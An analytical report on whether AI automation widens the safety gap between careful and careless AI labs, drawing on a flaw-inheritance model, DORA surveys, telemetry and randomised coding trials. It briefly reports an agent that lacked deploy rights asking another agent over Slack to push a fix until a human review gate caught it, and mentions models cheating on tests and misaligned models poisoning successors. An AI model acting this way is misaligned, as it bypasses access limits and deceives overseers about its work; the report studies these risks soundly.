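The formula counts each week's escaped defects separately, but a lab uses its current model to build the next one. A flawed model may write bad training data, grade its successor wrongly or miss bugs in the training code. Chan and colleagues, in their paper on an intelligence explosion, warn that misaligned systems, whose goals or behaviour differ from what their developers intended, could "poison" the development of their successors. Anthropic also considers it possible that the rare misalignment in today's models will compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood.

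A simple model shows how this could widen the gap. Each generation contains the flaws it inherits plus the new ones that escape:

flaws in the next model = share inherited × flaws in this model + new flaws

Suppose the careful lab adds 5 new flaws per generation and the careless lab adds 20. If neither passes on any flaws to its next model, the ratio is 4 to 1. If both pass on half of their flaws, the totals settle at 10 and 40, and the ratio stays the same. But a careful lab is also likely to find more of the old flaws. If it passes on half of them while the careless lab passes on 80%, the totals settle at 10 and 100, a ratio of 10 to 1. If each flaw produced more than one flaw in the next model, the total would grow without limit.

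With faster research, labs also reach these totals sooner. Nobody has measured the share of flaws that models inherit, and that share probably differs by type of flaw. A lab can fix a coding bug it notices, but a model's tendency to cheat on tests could survive because it makes the tests less informative.

### Lost expertise and higher stakes

Human reviewers may get worse at checking as they lose touch with the details of the work. In their paper on metrics, Chan and colleagues add that time pressure could make reviewers careless, and that AI-generated results could be harder to understand. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

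Losing expertise would hurt the careful lab more if its lead depends on experienced reviewers. If its catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, twice as many defects escape. The same ten-point fall at the careless lab, from 60% to 50%, increases escaped defects by only a quarter. Lost expertise could therefore shrink the ratio of escaped defects between the two labs by making the careful lab worse, and slowly enough that nobody notices at first.

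The formula also gives every defect the same harm, although each decision may matter more when progress is faster. If the harm per defect doubles at both labs, so does the difference in harm between them. But the difference could disappear if the careful lab has the more capable models and its defects are therefore more harmful. In case (a), its 25 escaped defects would do as much harm as the careless lab's 100 if each of the 25 did four times as much harm.

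### Forces in the other direction

Chan and colleagues also list several ways automation could make checking easier or less necessary. These ways differ in which lab benefits most.

Better models may make fewer mistakes. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that human-written Python had more defects than code from two of the three older AI models it tested, and fewer than code from the third.

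More recent estimates of the defect rate vary with what counts as a defect. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined a codebase written entirely by AI and found that 15 of 105 instances of code generation (14.3%) introduced errors that were corrected before the code was saved to the project's history. Eight were errors in tests and three were failures to update tests, leaving four (3.8% of the 105) in the code itself. Shen and colleagues put the rate at 18.6%, counting benchmark patches that passed the usual tests but failed stricter ones, though some of those tests may be too strict. The illustrative 5% is near the bottom of this range.

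If both labs use equally good models, a lower defect rate cuts their escapes by the same proportion. If the rate fell from 5% to 1%, it would cancel out a fivefold rise in output and return case (a) to 5 and 20 escapes, still a ratio of 4 to 1.

Review can also lower the defect rate, which favours the lab that does more of it. Clinton says that when an agent at Anthropic finds a new type of bug, the company updates its coding agents' instructions so that the agents avoid it in future. If this cut the careful lab's defect rate from 5% to 3% while the careless lab's stayed at 5%, the careful lab's escapes in case (a) would fall from 25 to 15, and the ratio would rise from 4 to nearly 7.

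Logs and continuous monitoring can catch problems that a code reviewer would never see. After a model upgrade, an Anthropic agent that could diagnose faults but not deploy fixes asked another Claude agent over Slack to push a fix on its behalf. A human review gate caught this, and Anthropic changed how it limits agents' access to one another. Any lab can record what its agents do, but it will catch more problems only if people or software examine the records and someone acts on the findings.

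The time that automation frees may not be enough for review to keep up with output. Suppose an engineer spends 5 hours a week on review, AI frees another 20 hours from coding, and there are now five times as many changes to review. If half of the freed time goes to review, the engineer reviews for 15 hours, three times as long as before, but each change gets only 60% of the review time it used to. Keeping the old level would take all 20 freed hours, leaving none for new research.

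## What do the DORA surveys show about AI as an amplifier?

Nobody has measured whether some AI labs' checks keep up with their output better than others'. But ordinary software companies face the same problem, and researchers have surveyed thousands of their staff. The best-known surveys come from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), which grew out of a 2013 study of how companies release software and joined Google Cloud in 2018.

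DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) calls AI an amplifier, which "magnifies the strengths of high-performing organizations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones". This implies that strong organisations gain more from AI than weak ones, which would widen the speed gap, and that AI makes weak organisations' problems worse, which could widen the harm gap. The survey supports the first claim much better than the second.

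### How the 2025 study worked

DORA ran its survey from 13 June to 21 July 2025, and 4,867 people answered. It recruited them through blog posts, emails and social media, and used a panel to fill in groups that those channels missed, so the respondents aren't a random sample of software workers. The researchers also collected more than 100 hours of qualitative data, including interviews with 78 software professionals. They used this data partly to form hypotheses to test in the survey.

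DORA scored each person's AI adoption by asking how often they turn to AI when they have a problem to solve, how much they rely on it and how much they trust its output. Someone who uses AI all day but distrusts it could therefore get the same score as someone who uses it less and accepts what it produces. This limits what the survey can show about care, because the score doesn't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of trusting it.

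To measure software delivery, DORA asked about five things, which it groups into two scores:

- Throughput covers how often a team releases changes, how long a finished change takes to reach users, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release.
- Instability covers the share of releases that cause problems needing an urgent fix, and the share that were unplanned and made only to repair a bug.

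Teams already differ a lot on these measures. About 17% of respondents said that 4% or fewer of their changes caused a failure, while about 18% said that more than 32% did.

DORA then used regression to compare people who had similar jobs, employers, products and working practices, as far as the survey could capture these, but different levels of AI adoption. It estimated how their outcomes differed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. A coefficient of 0.1, for example, would mean that a person whose adoption is one standard deviation higher reports an outcome 0.1 standard deviations higher.

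### Faster delivery, but still less stable

DORA's 2024 survey found that AI adoption was associated with worse software delivery. For every 25% increase in adoption, throughput was an estimated 1.5% lower and instability 7.2% higher. The writer Gene Kim, who worked on the original 2013 research, called this "the DORA 2024 anomaly" because many people had expected a coding tool to speed up delivery.

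In 2025 the result for throughput reversed, and people with higher AI adoption reported faster delivery. They also reported better code, better products and more time on valuable work, but no less burnout or friction (obstacles to their work). They still reported more instability. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that the association with instability was the second-largest of the ten in the survey, behind only the one with people's sense of their own effectiveness. The figures for the two years don't show whether the problem grew or shrank, because the 2024 results are in percentages and the 2025 results are in standard deviations.

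DORA suggests that throughput improved because people learned to use AI, companies reorganised around it and the tools got better. It says its data can't explain why instability didn't improve as well. One of its hypotheses is that AI leads people to submit larger changes, which are harder to review. That would fit the pattern of output growing faster than the capacity to check it.

DORA found no evidence for some people's argument that instability matters less if AI also helps teams repair failures quickly. Unstable delivery was associated with worse products and more burnout, however much AI people used. A careless team therefore can't assume that AI will limit the damage from its failures, at least not with the tools of mid-2025.

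### Testing the claim that AI amplifies

These results are averages, and an average can't show whether AI amplifies anything. If every team gained the same amount from AI, the average would be positive but the gap between strong and weak teams wouldn't change. To test the amplifier claim, DORA had to ask whether AI's association with an outcome depends on what the organisation is like. In simplified form, the regression becomes:

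outcome = *a* + *b* × adoption + *c* × capability + *d* × adoption × capability

Here a capability is a strength of the organisation, such as good internal data, measured in standard deviations from the average. The association between AI adoption and the outcome is *b* + *d* × capability. If *d* is zero, the association is the same in every organisation. If *d* is positive, AI adoption goes with a bigger improvement in organisations that have more of the capability, and statisticians call the capability a moderator.

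Suppose *b* is 0.10 and *d* is 0.05 (invented numbers). An organisation two standard deviations above average on the capability gains 0.20 from each extra standard deviation of AI adoption, and one two standard deviations below average gains nothing. The gap between them widens even though AI harms neither. If *d* were 0.10 instead, the strong organisation would gain 0.30 and the weak one would lose 0.10.

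DORA drew up 15 candidate capabilities and found substantial evidence that seven of them moderated AI's association with at least one outcome.

| Capability | Outcomes for which AI looked better where the capability was strong | Outcomes for which AI looked worse |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, well-communicated position on AI use | Individual effectiveness, organisational performance, friction and, less certainly, throughput | None reported |
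| Good-quality, accessible internal data | Organisational performance | None reported |
| Internal data that AI tools can use | Individual effectiveness, code quality | None reported |
| Strong version control (recording changes so that people can undo them) | Individual effectiveness, team performance | None reported |
| Work in small batches | Product performance, friction | Individual effectiveness |
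| Focus on users | Team performance | None reported |
| Good internal platform (shared tools and services for developers) | Organisational performance | Friction |

Most of these results fit the claim about strengths. AI adoption had a negligible association with organisational performance where an organisation's platform was poor, and a strong positive association where it was good. AI adoption was also associated with a larger improvement in organisational performance where value stream management, the practice of mapping how work flows from an idea to the customer, was strong.

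But in nearly all of these cases the weak organisations failed to benefit. The exception was user focus, or how far a team puts its users' experience first. AI adoption was associated with a large drop in team performance where user focus was very weak, and a small rise where it was very strong. This is the only capability for which AI's association changed from harmful to helpful, so it is the survey's best evidence that AI can make a struggling team worse. However, DORA measures team performance by asking how well colleagues innovate, adapt, collaborate and rely on one another, rather than by counting failures.

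Two results go against the claim. People in organisations with good platforms reported more friction as they adopted AI, perhaps because the platform blocked uses of AI that it shouldn't allow. AI also increased people's own effectiveness less if their team worked in small batches. DORA suspects that AI makes people feel effective mainly by helping them produce a lot of code at once, which working in small batches would prevent. It thinks the benefits of good platforms and small batches outweigh these drawbacks.

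### The missing result on failures

DORA's summary diagram of its seven capabilities and the outcomes they affect doesn't include instability. Of the seven, version control and small batches most resemble checking and repair, and DORA reports no evidence that either weakened the link between AI and instability. It says that reliance on rollback, the ability to undo a change, "does not directly reduce instability", though it suspects that rollback helps teams cope with it.

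This isn't strong evidence that the capabilities make no difference to failures. DORA set up its statistics to avoid false positives, even if that meant missing some real effects, and was especially sceptical about moderators. That was sensible, because 15 capabilities and ten outcomes make 150 combinations, and a few would look impressive by chance. But it also means DORA could have missed a modest effect on instability.

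The missing result matters because we can't tell from unequal gains in speed how the harm gap changes. Suppose two teams each release 100 changes a month, and 5 of the strong team's changes fail compared with 20 of the weak team's. AI then adds two percentage points to both failure rates, but only the strong team speeds up, to 150 releases. The strong team now has 10.5 failures a month and the weak team has 22. The difference falls from 15 to 11.5 because the strong team's extra releases bring extra failures. If AI had instead added eight points to the weak team's failure rate, that team would have 28 failures and the difference would have grown to 17.5. We can't tell from DORA's survey which case is closer to the truth.

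DORA's 2026 report on return on investment repeats the amplifier claim but doesn't settle the question either. The report is a follow-up to the 2025 survey, meant to help companies estimate what AI is worth to them, according to InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment* (2026). In it, DORA warns that giving AI to teams with slow manual testing will "simply accelerate the accumulation of technical debt" (shortcuts in code that make it harder to maintain). That is plausible, but the 2025 survey's results on moderators don't show it.

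The 2026 report also describes the rise in instability as temporary, part of a J-curve in which performance dips while people learn a new technology and then climbs above its old level. Throughput fits this pattern, since it fell with AI adoption in 2024 and rose with it in 2025. Instability doesn't yet, because it rose with adoption in both surveys. The report recommends small batches and strong version control to catch errors before they reach users. This may be good advice, but DORA's own moderator results don't support it.

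The report comes with a calculator. Its failure rates are assumptions that users are meant to replace with their own, though readers could easily mistake them for findings. In DORA's worked example, a company goes from 50 releases a year to 56, and its failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. At four hours of downtime per failure and $100,000 an hour, the extra failures cost $344,000 a year.

### Do careless teams go faster?

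DORA grouped respondents with similar scores on delivery, performance and well-being, which produced seven groups. The two groups with the best delivery, which together make up 40% of respondents, were both fast and stable. If skipping checks made teams faster, the fastest teams should instead tend to be unstable. DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is "a myth".

In the other groups, speed and stability don't always go together. One group, with 15% of respondents, was stable but slow. Another, with 10%, did badly at nearly everything. DORA describes a third group, with 7%, as having low throughput and high instability, yet also says it shows the danger of speed without stability. The 11% of respondents whose teams regularly release updates on systems that often break are probably the closest to a fast and careless group, and their products do poorly.

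So teams in the survey don't seem to gain much speed by being careless. This may be partly because DORA's measure of speed, its throughput score, includes how quickly teams recover from failed releases, and a team that tests well may have milder failures that it can fix sooner. The groups also describe teams at a single point in time. Well-funded teams with modern software might be both faster and more stable for reasons unrelated to how carefully they check their work.

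DORA also found slightly more instability in organisations with better internal platforms. It thinks this may be risk compensation, in which people take more risks because something protects them from the consequences. If a platform makes failures easy to reverse, teams may experiment more and accept more failures. An organisation with excellent tools could therefore have good reason to accept more failures than one with worse tools.

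### Why the survey can't show cause

In 2024, DORA's researchers wrote about the "effects" of AI. In the 2025 report they say they will write about comparisons instead, to avoid suggesting that they know what causes what. They don't always do so. The report's summary says that AI adoption "improves" throughput. DORA's lead, Harvey (2025), says the same in *DORA 2025*, and adds that the gain often comes with a loss of stability.

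Each respondent answered the survey once, so it can't show whether AI adoption came before or after the instability. AI may have made delivery less stable, but teams with unreliable software might also have turned to AI to help with a growing number of repairs. The change between 2024 and 2025 doesn't resolve this, because DORA compared two separate samples instead of following the same teams. The earlier survey was also smaller, with 3,000 respondents, according to TechTarget's *Google DORA*.

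The answers are also self-reported. More than 80% of respondents believe that AI has made them more productive, but DORA cites a trial by METR in which developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Self-reporting is a particular problem for the results on moderators, because the same person rates the AI, the platform and the company, and someone who likes their job might rate all three highly.

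The survey also measures AI adoption for each respondent but measures delivery for the organisation or product that person works on. A developer who uses a lot of AI on a team of twenty might have little influence on how often the team's releases fail.

### What the companies that log the work have found

Telemetry, the records that software tools keep automatically, avoids the problems of self-report. Two vendors have published telemetry relevant to the amplifier claim, and each sells products to address the problem its data show.

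Two numbers that people often credit to DORA come from the company Faros. According to Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, developers who used AI completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more proposed changes, while their organisations' delivery metrics stayed flat. Faros took these figures from its own data on more than 10,000 developers and published them in July 2025, two months before DORA's report. An online fact-check, *R0007/2026-03-20/C015* (2026), repeated the mistake, rating it "almost certain" that DORA had found them. The 91% rise in review time that Shen and colleagues cite seems to come from the same Faros data.

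The correction matters because DORA reports that throughput rose with AI adoption, and its survey would contradict itself if it had also found these numbers. The disagreement is between two different methods, which gave different answers about whether faster individuals make organisations faster. The Faros figures also don't directly measure amplification, because they compare heavier and lighter AI use without separating strong organisations from weak ones.

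CircleCI comes closer to testing that. Its service automatically builds and tests code when developers change it, and the company counts how often these workflows run. Powell and Schmitt (2026) say in *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* that the company analysed more than 28 million workflows from thousands of teams. Average throughput rose 59% in a year, but almost all of the growth went to the top teams. The bottom half of teams saw little or no improvement, according to CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026).

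Much of the extra work never reached users. Developers usually write a change on a feature branch, a separate copy of the code, and then merge it into the main branch, from which the company releases its software. At the median team, activity rose 15% on feature branches but fell 7% on the main branch. Main-branch activity grew meaningfully only among CircleCI's top 5% of teams, where it rose 26%.

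The gap has since widened a little. In the second quarter of 2026, CircleCI found that top teams ran 15.6 main-branch workflows a day and the median team about 1.7, a ratio of about nine to one, up from eight to one in its earlier comparison.

These figures fit the claim that AI's gains are unequal, but they don't show that the gains go to careful teams. The blog post *More code, less delivery* points out that the top 5% had an average workflow duration of six seconds, which is too short to do much building or testing. Some of these teams may be running trivial jobs very often, and others may be increasing their output quickly because they check almost nothing. If so, CircleCI's most successful group would include careless teams, which should struggle if AI is an amplifier. CircleCI also ranks teams by throughput, so a team can enter the top group by growing quickly, whatever its habits.

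CircleCI's figures on failures are also hard to interpret. The share of main-branch workflows that succeeded fell to 70.8% in the annual report, from the mid-80s in 2023 and 2024, and recovered to 76.7% by the second quarter. A failed workflow usually means that an automated test caught a problem before release. As with incidents in a lab's log, more failures could come from worse work or from better checking, and the figures don't show how many defects the tests missed.

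Kim's foreword to DORA's 2025 report describes a smaller example from Adidas, which tried AI tools with some of its nearly one thousand developers. Teams that could change their software independently and got quick feedback had productivity gains of 20% to 30%. Teams whose work was tied to the company's large central business system gained little or nothing. The comparison holds the employer constant, which DORA's survey can't do. But Adidas measured productivity partly by counting code changes, which can increase without customers getting anything useful.

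### Do the findings carry over to AI labs?

DORA's findings apply to AI labs only if labs resemble the surveyed teams in several ways, some of which are much more likely than others.

The work DORA surveys is similar to part of what AI labs do. Its respondents were most often full-stack developers (who work on both the visible and hidden parts of an application), engineering managers and back-end developers, and they typically worked on a product that was eight years old. Labs also run websites, payment systems and internal tools, and DORA's results probably apply to these reasonably well. They apply much less to research. A faulty data filter or a misread experiment doesn't cause an outage or call for an urgent fix, so it wouldn't count towards DORA's instability score, even if it damaged a model for months.

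AI labs use AI far more heavily than the respondents to DORA's survey did. In the survey, 61% of respondents never used AI as an agent that works on its own, and the median AI user spent two hours of their last workday using it. At Anthropic, agents now work several times as many hours as employees do. A relationship that holds between light and moderate use may not hold for very heavy use. Agents could make the instability worse by producing more code than anyone can read, or reduce it by writing tests that people never had time for.

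**Labs differ in the capabilities that matter.** The moderators can explain a gap between labs only if some labs have much more of these capabilities than others. Ordinary companies vary widely, and some still struggle to find their own data while others have excellent platforms. Frontier labs hire skilled engineers and build their own AI tools, so most of them may be near the top of that range. In the invented example above, with *d* at 0.05, two organisations four standard deviations apart differed by 0.20 in what they gained from AI. Two labs half a standard deviation apart would differ by only 0.025. Nobody has published data showing how far apart the labs are, and fast-growing or newer labs might be weaker than their reputation for engineering suggests.

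The assumption that a strong organisation is also a careful one fails most clearly. DORA's seven capabilities help a company deliver software that its users like, but none of them measures how thoroughly people review work, whether anyone looks for dangerous behaviour or whether managers will delay a release. A lab could have excellent data, a good internal platform and a clear policy telling staff to use AI for everything, and still do very little safety testing. If the amplifier claim holds, such a lab would gain a lot from AI. AI would help well-engineered labs more than badly engineered ones, which would widen the gap between careful and careless labs only to the extent that careful labs are also the better engineered ones.

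Being good at shipping products and being good at overseeing AI agents may go together to some degree, because logs, automated tests and the ability to undo changes are useful for both. But a lab has to choose to use them for oversight, and DORA didn't measure that choice.

**Speed and stability probably go together in ordinary software because failures slow down the team that causes them.** When a shop's website breaks, its own developers have to stop and repair it, so careful testing saves them time. The same is true at a lab when a bug crashes a training run. It is less true when a model behaves well in tests but helps someone write malicious software after release, because much of the damage falls on other people and may come to light only later. DORA's finding is therefore a reason to expect careful labs to be fast at work where mistakes quickly hurt the lab itself, but it gives little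 reason to expect this where failures are slow or hidden, which are the failures that worry safety researchers most.

DORA says that almost no person, team or organisation is average, and advises teams to compare their delivery with their own past performance instead of with other teams. There are only a few frontier labs, and they differ in products, staff and computing power, so even a reliable average over thousands of software teams would be a poor guide to which of two labs gains more from AI. Following DORA's advice would mean tracking each lab's failures as its use of AI grows, and then comparing the trends.

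## What do randomised trials show about who gains from AI tools?

DORA's survey shows that people who use more AI report faster but less stable delivery, but only randomised trials can show whether AI is the reason. In these trials, researchers randomly assign who uses AI, or on which tasks, and compare the results. Most trials of AI coding tools have found that AI speeds up work, and some suggest that less experienced people gain the most. These trials compared people or tasks within companies, so they don't show whether the gap between labs will narrow. That gap can grow even if AI helps weaker staff catch up with their colleagues.

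### What random assignment adds

Suppose developers who use AI finish 12 changes a week and those who don't finish 8. The difference has two parts:

difference between users and non-users = effect of AI on the users + difference that would have existed anyway

Say AI users finish 12 changes and non-users finish eight. If the users would have finished 11 without AI, perhaps because they are more skilled, then AI accounts for only one of the four extra changes. A survey can adjust for the differences it measures, such as job title, but not for those it doesn't. Random assignment makes differences between the groups zero on average, apart from the effect of AI, because who gets AI doesn't depend on skill or workload.

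Detailed records of people's work don't solve this problem. Epoch AI followed 41 contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Epoch AI rated 7% of their working days at 12 or more hours of engineering effort in late 2025, and 25% in the second quarter of 2026. It calls this suggestive but not causal evidence, because it doesn't know how long engineers without AI would have taken.

Much of the research on productivity has relied on surveys, and *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) warns that what developers report may not match what they ship. Even the better studies are hard to compare. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the literature, and a typical study used five of them. They conclude that AI assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple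 answer for every setting.

### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known trial measured both the effect developers expected AI to have on their speed and the effect it had. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were well known and averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed tasks that needed doing and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed, mostly using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor, and 110 without it.

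The researchers measured the percentage change in completion time:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Experts in economics predicted a 39% cut, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. After the study, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

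Becker and colleagues considered twenty possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add. The projects were large and complex. The AI was unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The researchers warn against applying the result to new projects or better tools, and AI has improved a great deal since early 2025.

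These projects also had strict standards. In early tests, an AI agent working alone could often write the core of a fix, but it typically left out documentation, tests or formatting that the project required. A laxer project could have accepted that work as it was and saved time. So the AI of early 2025 may have sped up careless projects more than careful ones, but the trial included no careless projects.

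The quality of the finished work looked similar with and without AI. However, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work when they could use AI, so reviewers probably had more to read.

### Why the follow-up trial went wrong

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers, and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). The results covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects.

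| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates from the second trial point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR also considers the data unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had not submitted tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do such tasks.

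Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to five of them and cuts the other five to two hours each, which reduces the total by 40%, from 100 hours to 60. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no time saved. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate how much AI helped these developers. It believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

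Some participants also ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. These problems would be worse at a frontier lab, where almost everyone relies on AI.

In a separate analysis published in February 2026, METR (2026) tried a cheaper method. It used an AI model to estimate how long seven of its technical staff would have needed, without AI, to do the work in 5,305 of their Claude Code sessions. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 times for one person to 13 times for another. METR treats these as rough upper limits on the real gain, partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

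The person with the largest saving ran more than two main agents at a time on average, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5. People who are good at managing several agents may therefore gain more from them, which could widen the differences between individuals. But this comparison covered only seven people, who chose their own ways of working.

### Acting on a gain that isn't there

An organisation that overestimates how much AI speeds up its work may end up cutting its checks. Suppose an engineer spends 30 hours a week on coding and 10 on review. The manager believes that AI has cut coding time by 20%, so assigns 25% more coding and expects it to fit in the same 30 hours. If AI has actually increased coding time by 19%, the coding takes nearly 45 hours, which is more than the engineer's 40-hour week and leaves no time for review.

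A lab that measured its speed would see the problem. If careless labs measure less, as seems plausible, misplaced confidence would widen the practice gap, but the trials don't test that link.

The well-known evidence that people misjudge their own speed is also thin. METR knows of only one study that compared people's reports with experimental results for the same people and the same measure, its own trial of 16 developers. Today's tools are much better, so the more likely mistake now is to overestimate a real gain. METR examined seven respondents to its 2026 survey who reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two measures of value. It could view public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It recommends that AI companies survey managers or productivity researchers, who may give less biased answers than the people doing the work.

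Measuring productivity by counting output instead of asking staff can also mislead a lab. Anthropic's merged code rose eightfold, but METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimates from that rise that coding agents have made the company's researchers only about 2.5 times as productive.

### Trials inside large companies

The largest trials took place earlier, with simpler tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed experiments in 2022 and 2023 with a total of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company randomly chose which developers or teams would get GitHub Copilot first. At that time, Copilot mainly suggested the next few lines as a developer typed.

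Many people who could use Copilot didn't. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Comparing users with non-users would bring back the selection bias that random assignment was meant to remove, so the researchers compared everyone invited with everyone not yet invited and scaled up the difference. For example, if an invitation raises average output by 10% and leads 40% of people to use the tool, the estimated effect on those people is 10% ÷ 0.4, or 25%. This assumes that an invitation doesn't change the output of people who ignore it.

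By this method, Copilot increased completed pull requests (proposed code changes) by an estimated 26%. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant.

The researchers also made estimates that didn't rely only on the random assignment, by comparing how developers' output changed when they adopted Copilot. These put the gain at 8% for Microsoft, less than a third of the experimental estimate, and 53% for Accenture, about three times the experimental estimate. Some of the difference between the methods is noise, but an observational study of these companies could easily have been wrong about which one gained more.

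#### What happened to quality

Cui and colleagues also had some data on quality. At Accenture, the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. (A build turns source code into a runnable program.) Developers there also ran almost twice as many builds, so they may have been accepting suggestions and then checking whether they worked. At Microsoft, the build success rate hardly changed, and the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%.

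So the same tool may have affected quality differently at two companies, as the amplifier claim would predict. But the estimates are noisy, and the experiments differed in training, location and timing. Nobody measured which company had the better engineering practices beforehand.

The approval rate is also hard to interpret. Reviewers might approve more changes because the code is better, or because it looks tidy and they read it less closely. To tell these apart, the researchers would have needed to know how many defects the reviewers missed.

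#### Who gained most

At Microsoft, developers who had joined more recently increased their output by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, compared with 8% to 13% for longer-serving staff. Junior staff gained 21% to 40%, and senior staff 7% to 16%. Most of these differences weren't statistically significant, but newer and junior staff gained more on every measure. Developers who had been less productive before the trial also accepted slightly more of the tool's suggestions, 25.9% compared with 24.2% for the others.

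Less experienced or lower-skilled workers also tended to benefit most from AI in research on call centres, consulting, legal questions and writing, which *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) summarises. AI seems to give them some of what their more skilled colleagues already know.

Google's results lean the other way. In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 of the company's engineers the same realistic task, which involved editing ten files, and let a randomly chosen half use three AI features (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). The AI group took 96 minutes on average and the other group 114. After adjusting for differences between the engineers, the researchers estimated that AI saved 21% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from a 40% saving to a 3% loss. Senior engineers may have gained slightly more than junior ones, and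 people who spent more of their day coding may also have gained more, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that AI couldn't yet close the skill gap on such a complex task.

Together, the trials provide moderate evidence that tools that suggest code narrow the gap between weaker and stronger programmers on simple tasks. They provide less evidence about long projects with agents, work that is much closer to what AI labs now do.

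### Levelling within firms and divergence between them

If people's gains from AI depended only on their own skill, AI that narrowed the gap between workers would also tend to narrow the gap between firms, because firms with weaker staff would gain more. But AI can narrow the gap between workers without narrowing the gap between firms if gains also depend on the firm, for instance on whether its tests are reliable or its data is easy for AI to use. The invented example below shows useful changes per week at two firms, each with one junior and one senior developer.

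| | Junior | Senior | Firm's total | Senior-to-junior ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong firm, before AI | 10 | 20 | 30 | 2.0 |
| Strong firm, with AI | 15 | 24 | 39 | 1.6 |
| Weak firm, before AI | 8 | 16 | 24 | 2.0 |
| Weak firm, with AI | 9.6 | 16 | 25.6 | 1.7 |

In both firms, the junior developer catches up with the senior one. But the strong firm's lead over the other grows from 6 changes (25%) to 13.4 (52%). A trial inside either firm would show the juniors catching up but not the growing gap between the firms, because everyone in the trial would share the same tests, data and managers.

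When AI tools help junior staff most, they can also add to reviewers' work. Suppose junior and senior staff each complete 50 of a team's 100 monthly changes, and AI tools raise their output by 40% and 7% respectively, as Cui and colleagues estimate for pull requests at Microsoft. The team would then complete about 124 changes, 57% of them by junior staff. Cui and colleagues note that the reviewer is often a more senior developer, so senior staff would have 40% more junior work to review. A firm can keep catching the same share of errors if it gives senior staff time for the extra review, but that share may fall if the firm counts only the extra output.

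One trial outside software comes closer to comparing firms. Shen and Tamkin describe a trial in which Otis and colleagues (2024) gave small-business owners in Kenya advice from GPT-4. The advice improved results at businesses that were already doing well and worsened them at those doing badly. This pattern fits the amplifier claim, and it appeared where the person using AI also ran the business. But a shopkeeper choosing which advice to follow has little in common with a lab deciding how to review code. The businesses also differed in revenue, which doesn't measure how carefully they worked.

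### Maintaining code and learning to check it

A careless lab might work faster now but more slowly later if AI-assisted code is harder to work with. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it is, with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned new developers to extend these solutions without AI.

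The new developers took about as long with code written using AI as with code written without it, and the quality of their work didn't differ significantly. In the first phase, AI users had finished about 31% faster at the median. This is some evidence that they saved time without making their code harder to maintain. But the experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents became common, and each solution was a single feature that a person had helped to write. A codebase that agents have extended for months with little review could be much harder to maintain.

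The effect on skills looks more worrying. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but that difference wasn't significant. According to Anthropic, where the researchers did this work, the largest gap in quiz scores was on debugging questions, which test whether people can find and explain errors.

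Scores seemed to depend on how participants used the AI. The four who let it do everything finished fastest, averaging 19.5 minutes, but scored 39%. The seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. A lab might therefore be able to protect its staff's skills without losing much time. But the participants chose these approaches themselves, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn.

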